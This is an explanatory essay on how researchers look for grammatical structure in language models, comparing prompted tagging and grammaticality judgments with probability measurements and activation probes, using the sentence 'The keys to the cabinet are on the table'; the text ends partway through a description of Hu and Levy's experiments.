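# Prompting language models for linguistic structure

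## Linguistic structure and how to look for it in a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of writing, without programming a grammar into it. Its sentences are still almost always grammatical, so it must have learned something about parts of speech, phrases and agreement. Researchers have spent a decade trying to find out what it learned.

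One way to look for linguistic structure in a language model is to prompt it. A prompt is the text a researcher gives the model to obtain an answer, without changing the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets). The researcher might ask for a label for every word, or for a judgment of whether a sentence is grammatical. The answers often conflict with other measurements of the same model. Following the dispute requires some grammar, a few scoring rules and a little probability. The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" can introduce nearly all of these.

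### One sentence and its analyses

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used this sentence to illustrate a difficulty. The verb must be plural to agree with "keys", but the singular noun "cabinet" comes just before it. A writer who made the verb agree with the nearest noun would write "is". Linguists call such an intervening noun an agreement attractor, and people sometimes make agreement errors because of attractors too.

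The simplest analysis tags each word with its part of speech. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes two sets of tags. Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates sentences in many languages by a common scheme, has 17 tags. The Penn Treebank set covers only English and has 36 core tags, which make finer distinctions. For example, "keys" is tagged NOUN in Universal Dependencies and NNS, a plural noun, in the Penn Treebank. Tagging takes some knowledge of context, because many words can be more than one part of speech. "Back" can be an adjective, a noun, a verb, an adverb or a particle. About 85% of the distinct words in two large English collections have only one possible tag, but the ambiguous ones are so common that they make up more than half of running text.

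Words also group into phrases. "The keys to the cabinet" is a phrase, and "they" could replace the whole of it. Nothing could replace "cabinet are on" in that way, although those three words stand side by side. A constituency tree shows the phrases nested inside one another:

```
S (sentence)
├── NP (noun phrase)
│   ├── NP  The keys
│   └── PP (prepositional phrase)
│       ├── P   to
│       └── NP  the cabinet
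└── VP (verb phrase)
    ├── V   are
    └── PP
        ├── P   on
        └── NP  the table
```

A dependency tree links every word except one, the root, directly to another word, its head, and names the relation between them. It does not group words into phrases. The table below gives the tags and the dependency tree under the Universal Dependencies scheme, along with a column of span labels discussed below.

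| Word | Tag | Head | Relation | Span label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET | keys | det (determiner) | B-NP |
| keys | NOUN | table | nsubj (subject) | I-NP |
| to | ADP | cabinet | case (preposition) | O |
| the | DET | cabinet | det | B-NP |
| cabinet | NOUN | keys | nmod (noun modifying a noun) | I-NP |
| are | AUX | table | cop (linking verb) | O |
| on | ADP | table | case | O |
| the | DET | table | det | B-NP |
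| table | NOUN | none | root | I-NP |

The rule in Universal Dependencies' *cop* makes the non-verbal part of the predicate the head, rather than a linking verb such as "are", because many languages leave the linking verb out. Russian expresses "Ivan is in Moscow" as "Ivan in Moscow", and under this rule the Russian and English trees match. Universal Dependencies' *Introduction* lists such matching across languages as an explicit goal of the scheme. The rule is a convention, and a different one would not be a mistake about English. Most people would expect "are" to be the root of the "keys" sentence, and Linzen and colleagues drew it more or less that way, with a direct link from "keys" to "are".

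The last column of the table represents phrases as labels on single words. In BIO labelling, B marks the first word of a span, I marks each later word in it, and O marks a word outside every span. Here the spans are the three short noun phrases. A fuller scheme would also mark "to" and "on" as B-PP and "are" as B-VP. The labels cannot show one phrase inside another, so they do not mark "The keys to the cabinet" as a single phrase.

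Researchers use the same labels for named entities, which are roughly things with proper names. The example sentence has none, but Jurafsky and Martin give one that does, "Jane Villanueva of United Airlines Holding discussed the Chicago route". The person's name is labelled B-PER for "Jane" and I-PER for "Villanueva". The organisation's name is labelled B-ORG for "United" and I-ORG for both "Airlines" and "Holding". The location, "Chicago", is labelled B-LOC, and the remaining words are labelled O.

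### Treebanks and scores

Researchers usually check a model's analysis against a treebank, a collection of sentences that experts have annotated with their grammatical structure. Some annotators annotate sentences from scratch, and others correct the output of an automatic parser. The first release of the Universal Dependencies project, in January 2015, contained 10 treebanks, and the November 2025 release contained 339, covering 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). The May 2026 release contains 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words (Zeman 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

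Tagging is usually scored by accuracy, the share of words given the right tag. Jurafsky and Martin report that ordinary taggers reach about 97% on English, roughly the same as people. But a program that ignores context and gives every word its most frequent tag already scores about 92%.

Accuracy works badly for spans such as names, because most words lie outside any name and a program could score well by labelling everything O. Researchers use F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of the spans found that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct spans that the system found):

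F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a system finds "The keys" and "the table" in the example sentence but misses "the cabinet". Both spans it found are correct, so precision is 1. It found two of the three spans, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

Dependency trees have two scores. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words given the right head, and the labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share given both the right head and the right relation. A parse of the example might contain two errors. It might attach "cabinet" to "table" instead of "keys", and it might correctly attach "keys" to "table" but label it an object instead of a subject. Eight of the nine words would then have the right head, so UAS would be 8/9, or 89%. Only seven would have both the right head and the right relation, so LAS would be 7/9, or 78%.

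Differences in convention can lower a parser's score more than real errors do. Universal Dependencies' *Clauses with Predication or Presentation of Location* makes the verb the head of a Dutch sentence meaning "The book lies on the table", because "lies" is a full verb and not a linking verb. A parser that treated "are" in the same way would make it the root and attach both "keys" and "table" to it. Three of the nine heads would then differ from the answer key, and UAS would fall to 67%, even though the parser had identified every grammatical relationship in the sentence correctly. A low score on a prompted parse may therefore result as much from not following the annotation manual as from getting English grammar wrong.

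### From the next word to the whole sentence

A language model's basic output is a list of probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spreads the rest over other words. Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but in English the difference seldom matters for the argument.

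These probabilities multiply. The probability of a sentence is that of its first word, times that of the second word given the first, and so on to the end:

P(sentence) = P(The) × P(keys, given "The") × P(to, given "The keys") × … × P(table, given "The keys to the cabinet are on the")

The result is the string probability. Researchers calculate it from the model's output probabilities rather than asking the model for it in a prompt. If each of the nine words had a probability of one in ten, the sentence would have a probability of one in a billion. Because these numbers are so small, researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities. They often divide the sum by the number of tokens so that long sentences do not score lower just because of their length.

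The probability a language model assigns to a string depends on more than grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) contrast the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a grammatical but odd sentence about a key so rusted that it would not fit the keyhole. The ungrammatical sentence is short and ordinary, and people almost certainly produce it more often. A model that has learned what people write should therefore assign it a higher probability despite the error.

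Minimal pairs avoid much of this problem. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature that makes one grammatical and the other not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". Both sentences have the same topic, length and rare words, so a difference in probability must come from the verb and its effect on what follows.

### Three instruments

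The most direct test on the example compares "are" with "is". *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) describes a version in which the researcher cuts the sentence off before the verb and counts the model correct if the right form scores higher. To use invented figures, a model that gives "are" a probability of 0.30 after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" 0.06 would pass. Comparing the two complete sentences usually gives the same result, because the probabilities of the first five words are identical and cancel. If "on the table" is equally likely after either verb, the grammatical sentence is five times as probable as the other. The test does not require either probability to be high or the model to understand a question.

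Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each word at each layer as it processes a sentence. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a linguistic property from these activations, leaving the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues built a probe for grammaticality. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg, an archive of books, and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They ran the originals and the damaged copies through a model and kept the activations at the last token. The probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the sentence is grammatical. Training finds the weights that best separate the originals from the damaged copies. A working probe should score the example with "are" higher than the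 one with "is", although it was never explicitly trained on agreement.

Researchers can also probe for whole trees. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) describes a structural probe, which transforms the activations so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the dependency tree. In the example, "cabinet" and "are" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, which connects "cabinet" to "keys", "keys" to "table", and "table" to "are". After the probe estimates every distance, a standard algorithm joins all the words into the tree with the shortest total length, and the researcher checks that tree against the treebank. The method works far better than using the raw activations, but it is biased towards linking words that are close together.

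Researchers can also prompt the model. They might write "Is the following sentence grammatical? The keys to the cabinet is on the table. Answer:" and see whether "yes" or "no" comes next. The model's reply is a prompted judgment, which many papers call a metalinguistic judgment because it is language about language. Researchers can ask for the tags or the tree in the same way. In structured prompting, the model labels one word at a time, and each predicted label is added to the prompt before the next word.

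A model still answers a prompt by predicting the next word. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, it can answer a question because answers are probable continuations of questions in its training text. Comparing "are" with "is" uses the probability of the words in the sentence, whereas prompting uses the probability of "yes" after a question about the sentence. To answer that question correctly, a model has to connect what it has learned about agreement with the word "grammatical" and with the pattern of answering questions. It could fail to make that connection and still prefer "are" every time. It could also answer correctly for reasons unrelated to its own use of language, for instance by repeating a rule from a grammar book.

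How readily a model answers a question depends on its training. A base model is trained only to predict the next word, and may continue a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow instructions and answer questions, often on hundreds of thousands of examples. Researchers can help a base model answer by putting solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, and a few-shot prompt has several. Instruction tuning makes prompting easier but the other comparisons harder, because it also shifts the next-word probabilities. Wang and colleagues left instruction-tuned models out of their study for this reason.

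### From agreement tests to prompts

The 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues set the pattern for testing neural networks on grammar. They used LSTMs, the leading type of network at the time, which read one word at a time, and drew about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia. A network trained specifically to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural erred in only 0.83% of cases. Most cases were easy, though, and a version given only the nouns still got about 95% right. With four attractors between subject and verb, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%, and a network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases. The researchers concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn such dependencies. Results from later models overturned that conclusion, and by 2018 Marvin and Linzen were testing language models on agreement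 with template-built sentences such as "The customer that hates the dancer laughs".

Prompting grew out of fill-in-the-blank tests. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues' *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* gave models statements with a missing word, such as the birthplace of Dante, to see which facts they had stored. The two methods that now compete both date from 2020. Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs that extends the are-or-is comparison to many other rules of grammar. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that a large enough model could perform a new task given a few demonstrations in its prompt. Researchers could now ask a model directly for a grammatical analysis, and they soon had to reconcile the results with those from minimal pairs.

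### Four views of a prompted answer

In The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?*, Terra Blevins argues that prompting can reveal linguistic structure the model already has, because a few examples in a prompt teach it very little. Hu and Levy (2023) found that prompted judgments can underestimate what a model knows, which makes them a poor substitute for string probabilities. Leivada and colleagues object that linguists do not assess people by comparing probabilities across minimal pairs, and on this view models and people should be given the same test. Wang and colleagues prefer evidence from a model's activations, because their probe of these distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more reliably than string probabilities did.

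## The case that prompts can read structure out of a model

Blevins argues in The Gradient that when a model tags words from a prompt, almost everything it needs for the task must already have been inside it. A model that reads ten tagged sentences in a prompt and tags an eleventh keeps the same parameters, and ten sentences are far too few to teach English grammar from scratch. When researchers instead fine-tune a model (train it further) to tag words, or train a probe on its activations, they adjust parameters on annotated sentences, so some of the grammar they then measure may come from those sentences. Blevins also considers grammar a good subject for this kind of test because linguists have defined it precisely and every text contains it. With many other kinds of knowledge, it is unclear whether the model has any to measure.

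Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend prompting more generally. They propose treating a language model as a new kind of organism, trained rather than programmed, and prompting as its behavioural science. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, would then correspond to neuroscience. They borrow David Marr's distinction between three questions about a system: what it does and why, what procedure it follows, and how it physically carries out that procedure. In their view, prompting is best at answering the first and work on a model's internals at answering the last. One of their examples is a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Using prompts alone, researchers found that a model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. This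 pattern strongly suggests that the model learned the ability from text on the internet.

Critics of prompting complain that trivial changes of wording can change the answer, and that a researcher can keep rewriting a prompt until the score looks good. Holtzman and Tan reply to the first complaint that the sensitivity is useful data about what influences a model. They reply to the second that a model on its own gives no answers, so researchers should evaluate the model together with a prompt and a method of choosing the output. That is reasonable, but it makes Blevins's inference harder. If a tagging score belongs to the combination, researchers still have to show how much of it is due to the model. Holtzman and Tan also admit that people can easily confuse their own understanding of a word with the model's. A model that produces "NOUN" in the right places may or may not have anything like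 a linguist's category of noun.

Blevins had already worked on both problems in 2022, in experiments with Hila Gonen and Luke Zettlemoyer.

### Labelling one word at a time

An ordinary prompt asks for one answer, but tagging needs an answer for every word. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, introduced structured prompting for this purpose. The prompt contains hardly any explanation of the task. It shows some sentences, each followed by a tagged copy, and then the new sentence followed by the beginning of its own tagged copy. With one demonstration instead of the usual ten, it would look roughly like this:

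```
Context: The dog barks .
Tagged: The_DET dog_NOUN barks_VERB ._PUNCT

Context: They can fish
Tagged: They_
```

The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The researchers ignore everything except the 17 Universal Dependencies tags, take the most probable tag, and add it to the prompt along with the next word. They repeat this until they reach the end of the sentence. The table works through the example with invented probabilities.

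| The prompt ends with | Most probable continuations | Label added |
|---|---|---|
| They_ | PRON 0.90, DET 0.03, NOUN 0.02 | PRON |
| They_PRON can_ | MD 0.42, AUX 0.38, VERB 0.10 | AUX |
| They_PRON can_AUX fish_ | VERB 0.75, NOUN 0.15, ADV 0.02 | VERB |

In the second row, the most probable continuation is MD, the Penn Treebank's tag for words like "can". That tag is sensible but comes from the wrong tagging scheme. The method chooses only from a fixed set of labels, so its output is AUX (auxiliary verb) instead.

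The third row depends on the second. "They can fish" could also describe people who put fish into cans. If the model had labelled "can" as VERB, the prompt would end with "They_PRON can_VERB fish_", and NOUN might be the most likely next label, with a probability of 0.70. Feeding each label back helps the model keep its analysis consistent. But a wrong label also stays in the prompt and can lead to another, because the method never revises earlier labels.

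Some labels are longer than one token, and multiplying the probabilities of several tokens would count against them. Blevins and colleagues score such a label by the average log probability of its tokens:

score(label) = [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …] ÷ number of tokens

Suppose a model gives the single-token label NOUN a probability of 0.30. It splits PROPN (proper noun) into "PROP", with a probability of 0.25, and "N", with 0.90. The product for PROPN is 0.225, so NOUN scores higher. If we instead average the natural log probabilities of each label's tokens, PROPN gets −0.75 and NOUN gets −1.20, so PROPN scores higher. Averaging can overcorrect for label length, and arguably does here. Hardly anything except "N" could follow "PROP", so the second token raises PROPN's average without adding any evidence that the word is a name.

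For phrases and names, the model chooses among B, I and O labels in the same way. Ruling out impossible sequences, such as an I-PER that does not continue a person's name, made hardly any difference to the scores.

### Results on GPT-NeoX

The main experiments used GPT-NeoX, an openly released base model from EleutherAI with 20 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 10 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data, covering all the labels where possible. The researchers ran every experiment five times, with different demonstrations but the same 1,000 test sentences. The tagging sentences came from GUM, an English treebank in the Universal Dependencies collection. The other two tasks were named entity recognition and chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases that do not nest.

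Blevins and colleagues compared the model with two simple baselines. The cruder one gives every word the most common label. The other, the per-word baseline, gives each word the label it had most often in the full training set. This baseline uses far more annotated text than ten sentences, but it ignores context.

| Task | GPT-NeoX, no demonstrations | GPT-NeoX, 10 demonstrations | Per-word baseline | Most common label |
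|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging (accuracy, %) | 17.2 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 17.8 |
| Named entities (F1, %) | 3.8 | 58.1 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Chunking (F1, %) | 1.1 | 57.6 | 61.8 | 0.0 |

With ten demonstrations, GPT-NeoX beat the per-word baseline by 2.8 points on tagging and 10.5 on named entities, but scored 4.2 points below it on chunking. Its tagging accuracy was still well below the 97% that ordinary taggers reach. The researchers suspect that the model did worse on chunking and named entities because it had to work out where each span begins and ends and what kind it is. Full parse trees have proved even harder for prompted models.

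The best support for Blevins's view may be how quickly the tagging score rises with demonstrations. Without any, GPT-NeoX did slightly worse than a program that gives every word the same tag. One demonstration raised its score to 70.8%, five raised it to 81.7%, and more added little. A single tagged sentence can show the model the task and the output format, but it is too little to teach the parts of speech of English. The score for named entities rose more gradually, from 10.3% with one demonstration to 40.6% with five and 58.1% with nine. The researchers' explanation is that names are sparse, so one or two sentences contain few examples.

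Larger models generally did better. On tagging, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, scored 64.4%, while GPT-J, with 6 billion, scored 83.1%, nearly the same as GPT-NeoX. Chunking scores were erratic, however. A model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 53.2% and the larger GPT-J only 39.6%. It seems unlikely that GPT-J encodes less information about phrases, so something else probably affected its score.

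Accuracy on words whose tag depends on the sentence is a better test of grammatical knowledge than overall accuracy. Blevins reports in The Gradient that GPT-NeoX correctly tagged words such as "end", "walk" and "plants", which can be nouns or verbs, at least 80% of the time. Most of its errors were between closely related tags, such as nouns and proper nouns, or auxiliaries and other verbs.

GPT-NeoX also made similar errors when given different sets of demonstrations. Blevins and colleagues counted how often it confused each label with each other label. Between sets, the average rank correlation of these counts was 0.77 for tagging, 0.83 for named entities and 0.88 for chunking. If the model had been learning the categories from the demonstrations, we would expect its errors to vary more. The choice of demonstrations still mattered somewhat, with a 4.8-point difference in tagging accuracy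 between the best and worst sets.

### Failures of the method

In the layout above, the model sees each word again just before it has to label it. Changing the delimiter and other small formatting details made little difference, but this repetition was essential. When the researchers asked GPT-J for only a list of labels, its performance fell by 84% on tagging and 79% on named entities. If these are proportional falls, like most of the paper's other percentages, tagging accuracy dropped from about 83% to about 13%, which is worse than giving every word the same tag. GPT-J had the same parameters in both cases, so it had not lost any knowledge of grammar. It probably lost its place in the sentence, because without the repeated words it has to keep track of which word comes next, which has nothing to do with parts of speech.

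The method also failed on OPT, a family of models from Meta. In preliminary tests, the OPT models did much worse than the EleutherAI models on tagging and named entities, and they did not improve with size, even at 66 billion parameters. Blevins and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models also did poorly. With five demonstrations, GPT-Curie reached 66.3% on tagging, against 79.0% for GPT-J, which is about the same size. GPT-Davinci, with about 175 billion parameters, reached only 65.9% with ten demonstrations. The comparison is not quite fair to Davinci because, to save money, the researchers had it generate the whole tagged sentence freely instead of choosing from fixed labels, and it often broke the format on long sentences. When they counted only the output before the format broke, it scored 78.0%.

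These models wrote fluent English, so it is implausible that they encoded much less about nouns and verbs than GPT-J did. A low score from structured prompting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks grammatical information. A high score is better evidence that a model has it, provided the answers did not come from somewhere else.

### Changing the labels

Language models train on text from the web, which includes treebanks, so a model might tag well because it has seen a lot of tagged text rather than because it learned the parts of speech from ordinary writing. Researchers call it contamination when the training data includes test material or similar annotated material.

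Blevins and colleagues tested this objection by keeping the sentences and changing the labels. In one version they replaced the tags with English words, such as "adjective" for ADJ. In another they used arbitrary numbers, from 11 to 27 for the parts of speech. In a third they shuffled the original tags, so that every noun might be labelled ADV and every adverb DET. The demonstrations used the new labels consistently, so a model that learned the task entirely from the prompt should have done about equally well with every set of labels.

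| Labels | Tagging accuracy (%) | Named entities, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.6 | 58.1 |
| English words | 78.1 | 56.9 |
| Arbitrary numbers | 62.0 | 40.4 |
| Shuffled | 41.4 | 19.8 |

GPT-NeoX clearly had prior knowledge of the labels. Shuffling them halved its tagging accuracy, and in 61.4% of the resulting errors the model gave the word its true label. For nouns the share was 93.9%. This happens because the model still works by predicting the next token, and "NOUN" regularly appeared with nouns in its training data. Ten demonstrations that give nouns some other label are weak evidence against that association, so the model often still labels nouns "NOUN".

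The shuffled score understates how often the model identified the right class. The model gave the shuffled label for 41.4% of words. For 61.4% of the rest, or about 36% of all words, it gave the true label, which counted as wrong. It therefore identified the right class about 77% of the time, close to its score with English words.

Some prompts happened to contain no example of a particular label, and the results on these prompts are further evidence of prior knowledge. When no demonstration contained ADJ or PUNCT, GPT-NeoX still labelled about half of the adjectives and punctuation marks correctly, so it must have learned those labels in training. But it almost never tagged auxiliaries correctly unless the prompt contained their tag.

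The number labels are the more important test for Blevins's view, because "18" has no prior connection with nouns. A demonstration can teach the model that "dog" is an 18. To give the same label to a noun that isn't in the demonstrations, the model has to treat the two words as similar already. An accuracy of 62% suggests that it often did. The same parts of speech also tended to be easy or hard under all three sets of labels (the original labels, English words and numbers), with rank correlations above 0.9. This fits the idea that the model drew on the same knowledge each time, though some classes, such as punctuation, would be easy for almost any method.

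### Annotated text in the training data

GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so Blevins and colleagues could search its training data for the labels. They found many, including about 33,000 instances of the tag NOUN between tabs, as it appears in Universal Dependencies files. This is not very surprising, since Universal Dependencies keeps its treebanks on GitHub and the Pile includes text from GitHub.

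They looked more closely at CCONJ, the tag for coordinating conjunctions such as "and". Of its occurrences, 77% were in documents in other languages, including Finnish, German and Arabic. But more than 1,300 matched sentences in the English Web Treebank, and 155 of those came from its test set. The researchers found no sentences from the GUM test set, which they used, even when they searched for whole documents and individual lines. GPT-NeoX was therefore probably not trained on the answers to this test, but it was trained on many sentences labeled in the same way.

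Annotated names were much rarer. The most frequent label the researchers searched for, B-PER, occurred 5,655 times, but only 26 of the 100 occurrences they checked concerned named entities. B-PER is also the name of a laboratory reagent. Much of the relevant material was code or explanations of the task, and some of the annotated examples were wrong. This difference between the tasks matches what happened when the tags were replaced with English words. The change lowered the score by 5.4 points on tagging, where annotated text was plentiful, and by 1.2 points on named entities, which is within the margin of error. Blevins and colleagues suggest that the 5.4-point drop roughly measures how much the model gained from having seen tagged text.

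That estimate is probably too low. The words "noun" and "adjective" are common in dictionaries and grammar books, so a model can associate them with the right words without having discovered the categories itself. It could also have learned the categories from treebanks and translated NOUN into "noun". Switching to English words removes the exact format of the treebanks, but leaves most of what a model could have learned from them.

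The result with numbers as labels is harder to explain as memory of labels, but it has other problems. The model scored 62%, far below the per-word baseline. The ten demonstrations also contain many of the most common words and punctuation marks, which a model could label in a new sentence by copying. Blevins and colleagues' baselines use the full training set, so it is unclear how well a program would do by looking up words in the same ten demonstrations. And a model that had learned from treebanks which words belong together could attach numbers to those groups as easily as names. Researchers have since tried to avoid this problem with tasks that involve deleting words and with invented languages.

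The experiments show that GPT-NeoX was doing more than reproducing familiar labels. It remains unclear whether it learned the categories from ordinary text or from text that people had already annotated. The answer doesn't affect Blevins's narrower claim that the knowledge was in the model before the prompt, but it matters a great deal for the claim that a model trained only to predict text discovers grammar by itself.

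### What a demonstration can teach

The narrower claim also assumes that demonstrations teach the model very little. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found support for this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested models of up to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a review is positive, normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt. When they replaced the correct answers in the demonstrations with random ones, performance usually fell by no more than 5 points, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models could hardly have been learning the task from random answers.

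Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, performance fell by between 3 and 16 points in most of the setups they tried. Demonstrations that didn't pair texts with answers were about as useful as no demonstrations. They concluded that demonstrations mostly show a model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to lay them out, and that the model can already match texts with answers.

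This result differs from the one with shuffled tags, which cut GPT-NeoX's accuracy in half, mainly because the two studies scored answers differently. Min and colleagues counted the true answer as correct, so a model could do well by ignoring the bad labels. Blevins and colleagues counted the shuffled label as correct, so a model that ignored the demonstrations did badly. In both experiments, models fell back on what they had learned in training.

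Larger models are more likely to follow the labels in their demonstrations, even when those labels are wrong. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the demonstration labels, marking positive reviews as negative and vice versa, and scored the answers against the true labels. Small models mostly kept giving the true answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the demonstrations, and its average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance. Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow the reversed labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM base models could fall to 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions stayed at or above chance even when every label was wrong.

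More recent small models still have trouble with reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correct demonstrations, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly. With eight reversed ones it got 47.4%, about chance, so the demonstrations disrupted the old association without replacing it.

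Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish between prompts that let a model recognise a task it already knows and prompts that teach it a new connection between inputs and labels. They measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract ones, such as numbers, whose meaning changed from prompt to prompt. Recognition worked even in small models and hardly improved with model size or more demonstrations, while learning improved with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with normal ones. So OPT can learn from demonstrations, and its failure at structured prompting must have some other cause.

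These results weaken the inference from "the prompt changed no parameters" to "the model already knew the answer", because a large model can learn a new rule from its prompt without any change to its parameters. GPT-NeoX must have learned something this way to score 62% with numbers as labels, since only the prompt showed what the numbers stood for. But learning which number stands for which class is much less than learning the classes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that apparent learning may be the model matching the demonstrations to concepts it acquired in training. Blevins's inference still seems sound for English parts of speech and a prompt of ten sentences, but it becomes weaker as models get larger and prompts get longer.

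### The method since 2022

GPT-NeoX is very weak by the standards of 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The method had some influence. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) used the same style of prompt to test GPT-3.5-Turbo on tagging and named entities in more than 30 languages, but later work has mostly moved to other prompts.

In *Decomposed Prompting*, Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked models about one word at a time and, unlike in structured prompting, left the model's earlier labels out of the prompt. They compared the two methods on three instruction-tuned models, using Universal Dependencies tags and scoring by F1. The table gives the English results.

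| Model | Structured, no demonstrations | Separate, no demonstrations | Structured, with demonstrations | Separate, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 33.1 | 58.2 | 68.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 47.6 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 65.2 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 85.0 |

Separate prompts did better in every case but one, and also on average across 37 other languages. They ran 6.7 times as fast when the prompts contained demonstrations. Any benefit from keeping the labels consistent was evidently smaller than the harm from the longer chain of labels or from a prompt less explicit than the separate ones, which name the word and ask for its part of speech in a sentence. But separate prompts cannot properly handle a word that occurs twice in a sentence with different tags, as "can" does in "They can open the can".

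Without demonstrations, the same Llama model scored 47.6 or 67.3, depending on how Nie and colleagues prompted it. Its knowledge of English was the same in both cases. This supports Blevins's claim that a good prompt can bring out knowledge already in the model. It also means that none of these scores measures how much the model knows, since a better prompt might bring out more.

Newer models need less help identifying the task. *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs* (2026) tested models on texts in medieval Romance languages and found that demonstrations added 2.9 to 10.2 points to tagging accuracy. The first demonstration alone had added more than 50 points for GPT-NeoX on modern English. The languages and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model that can already follow an instruction has less to gain from seeing the format.

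Prompted tagging can now beat conventional software, at least on difficult text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on English letters from 1690 to 1784, with spellings such as "grat" and "destress". The tag set was much finer than the one Blevins and colleagues used, with 139 tags in the data. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached about 97% accuracy, against 94.3% for CLAWS, a conventional tagger. On a lower-class woman's especially irregular letter, the best run scored 96.3% and CLAWS 77.4%. The models were weaker on rare tags, and the best average F1 was only about 87% when every tag counted equally.

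The good results on irregular spelling are hard to explain if the models simply look up words they have seen with a tag. But instead of giving ten short demonstrations, Tichý and colleagues sent a separate request for each word, with the complete tag set and many examples in the prompt. They also tried adding either the detailed tagging guidelines or the whole set of annotated training letters. Overall accuracy was about the same, but the training letters improved the average F1 by about 10%. At least some of the models' information about the rare tags must therefore have come from the prompt.

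## The case for measuring probabilities instead of asking

GPT-J's tagging accuracy collapsed when Blevins and colleagues stopped repeating each word beside its label, although its knowledge of English had not changed. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that any question about language can similarly understate what a model knows, because the model must both have the knowledge and be able to report it. They conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Some linguists had drawn stronger conclusions, including Dentella and colleagues, who prompted GPT-3 for judgments of rare constructions and concluded that it lacked understanding even of common words.

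Hu and Levy's alternative is to read the model's probabilities directly. Suppose a researcher gives a model "The keys to the cabinet" and separately asks it which word is most likely to come next in that sentence. If the model's answers perfectly reflected its predictions, every word would get the same probability both times, so any difference must come from the asking.

### Four experiments

Hu and Levy compared the two methods on four tasks, which they ranked roughly by distance from ordinary next-word prediction.

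| Task | Items | Direct measurement | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the actual last word | Asks for the next word |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which last word is more probable | Asks which of the two words is more likely |
| Sentence judgment | 735 minimal pairs | Which sentence is more probable | Asks about each sentence separately, "Yes" or "No" |
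| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | The same | Shows both sentences and asks which is better, "1" or "2" |

Each news item consisted of a headline and the first sentence of its article, with the sentence's last word removed. The articles came from one week in March 2023, so the models are very unlikely to have seen them in training. The minimal pairs included 390 from BLiMP and 345 from SyntaxGym, both collections of English grammar tests.

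Hu and Levy wrote three kinds of prompt for each task, none with demonstrations. Applied to the "keys" sentence, the versions for word prediction look roughly like this:

| Method | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| Direct | The keys to the cabinet |
| Simple question | What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence? The keys to the cabinet |
| Instruction | You are a helpful writing assistant. Tell me which word is most likely to come next in this sentence: The keys to the cabinet |
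| Complex question | Here is the beginning of an English sentence: The keys to the cabinet… What is the best next word? Answer: |

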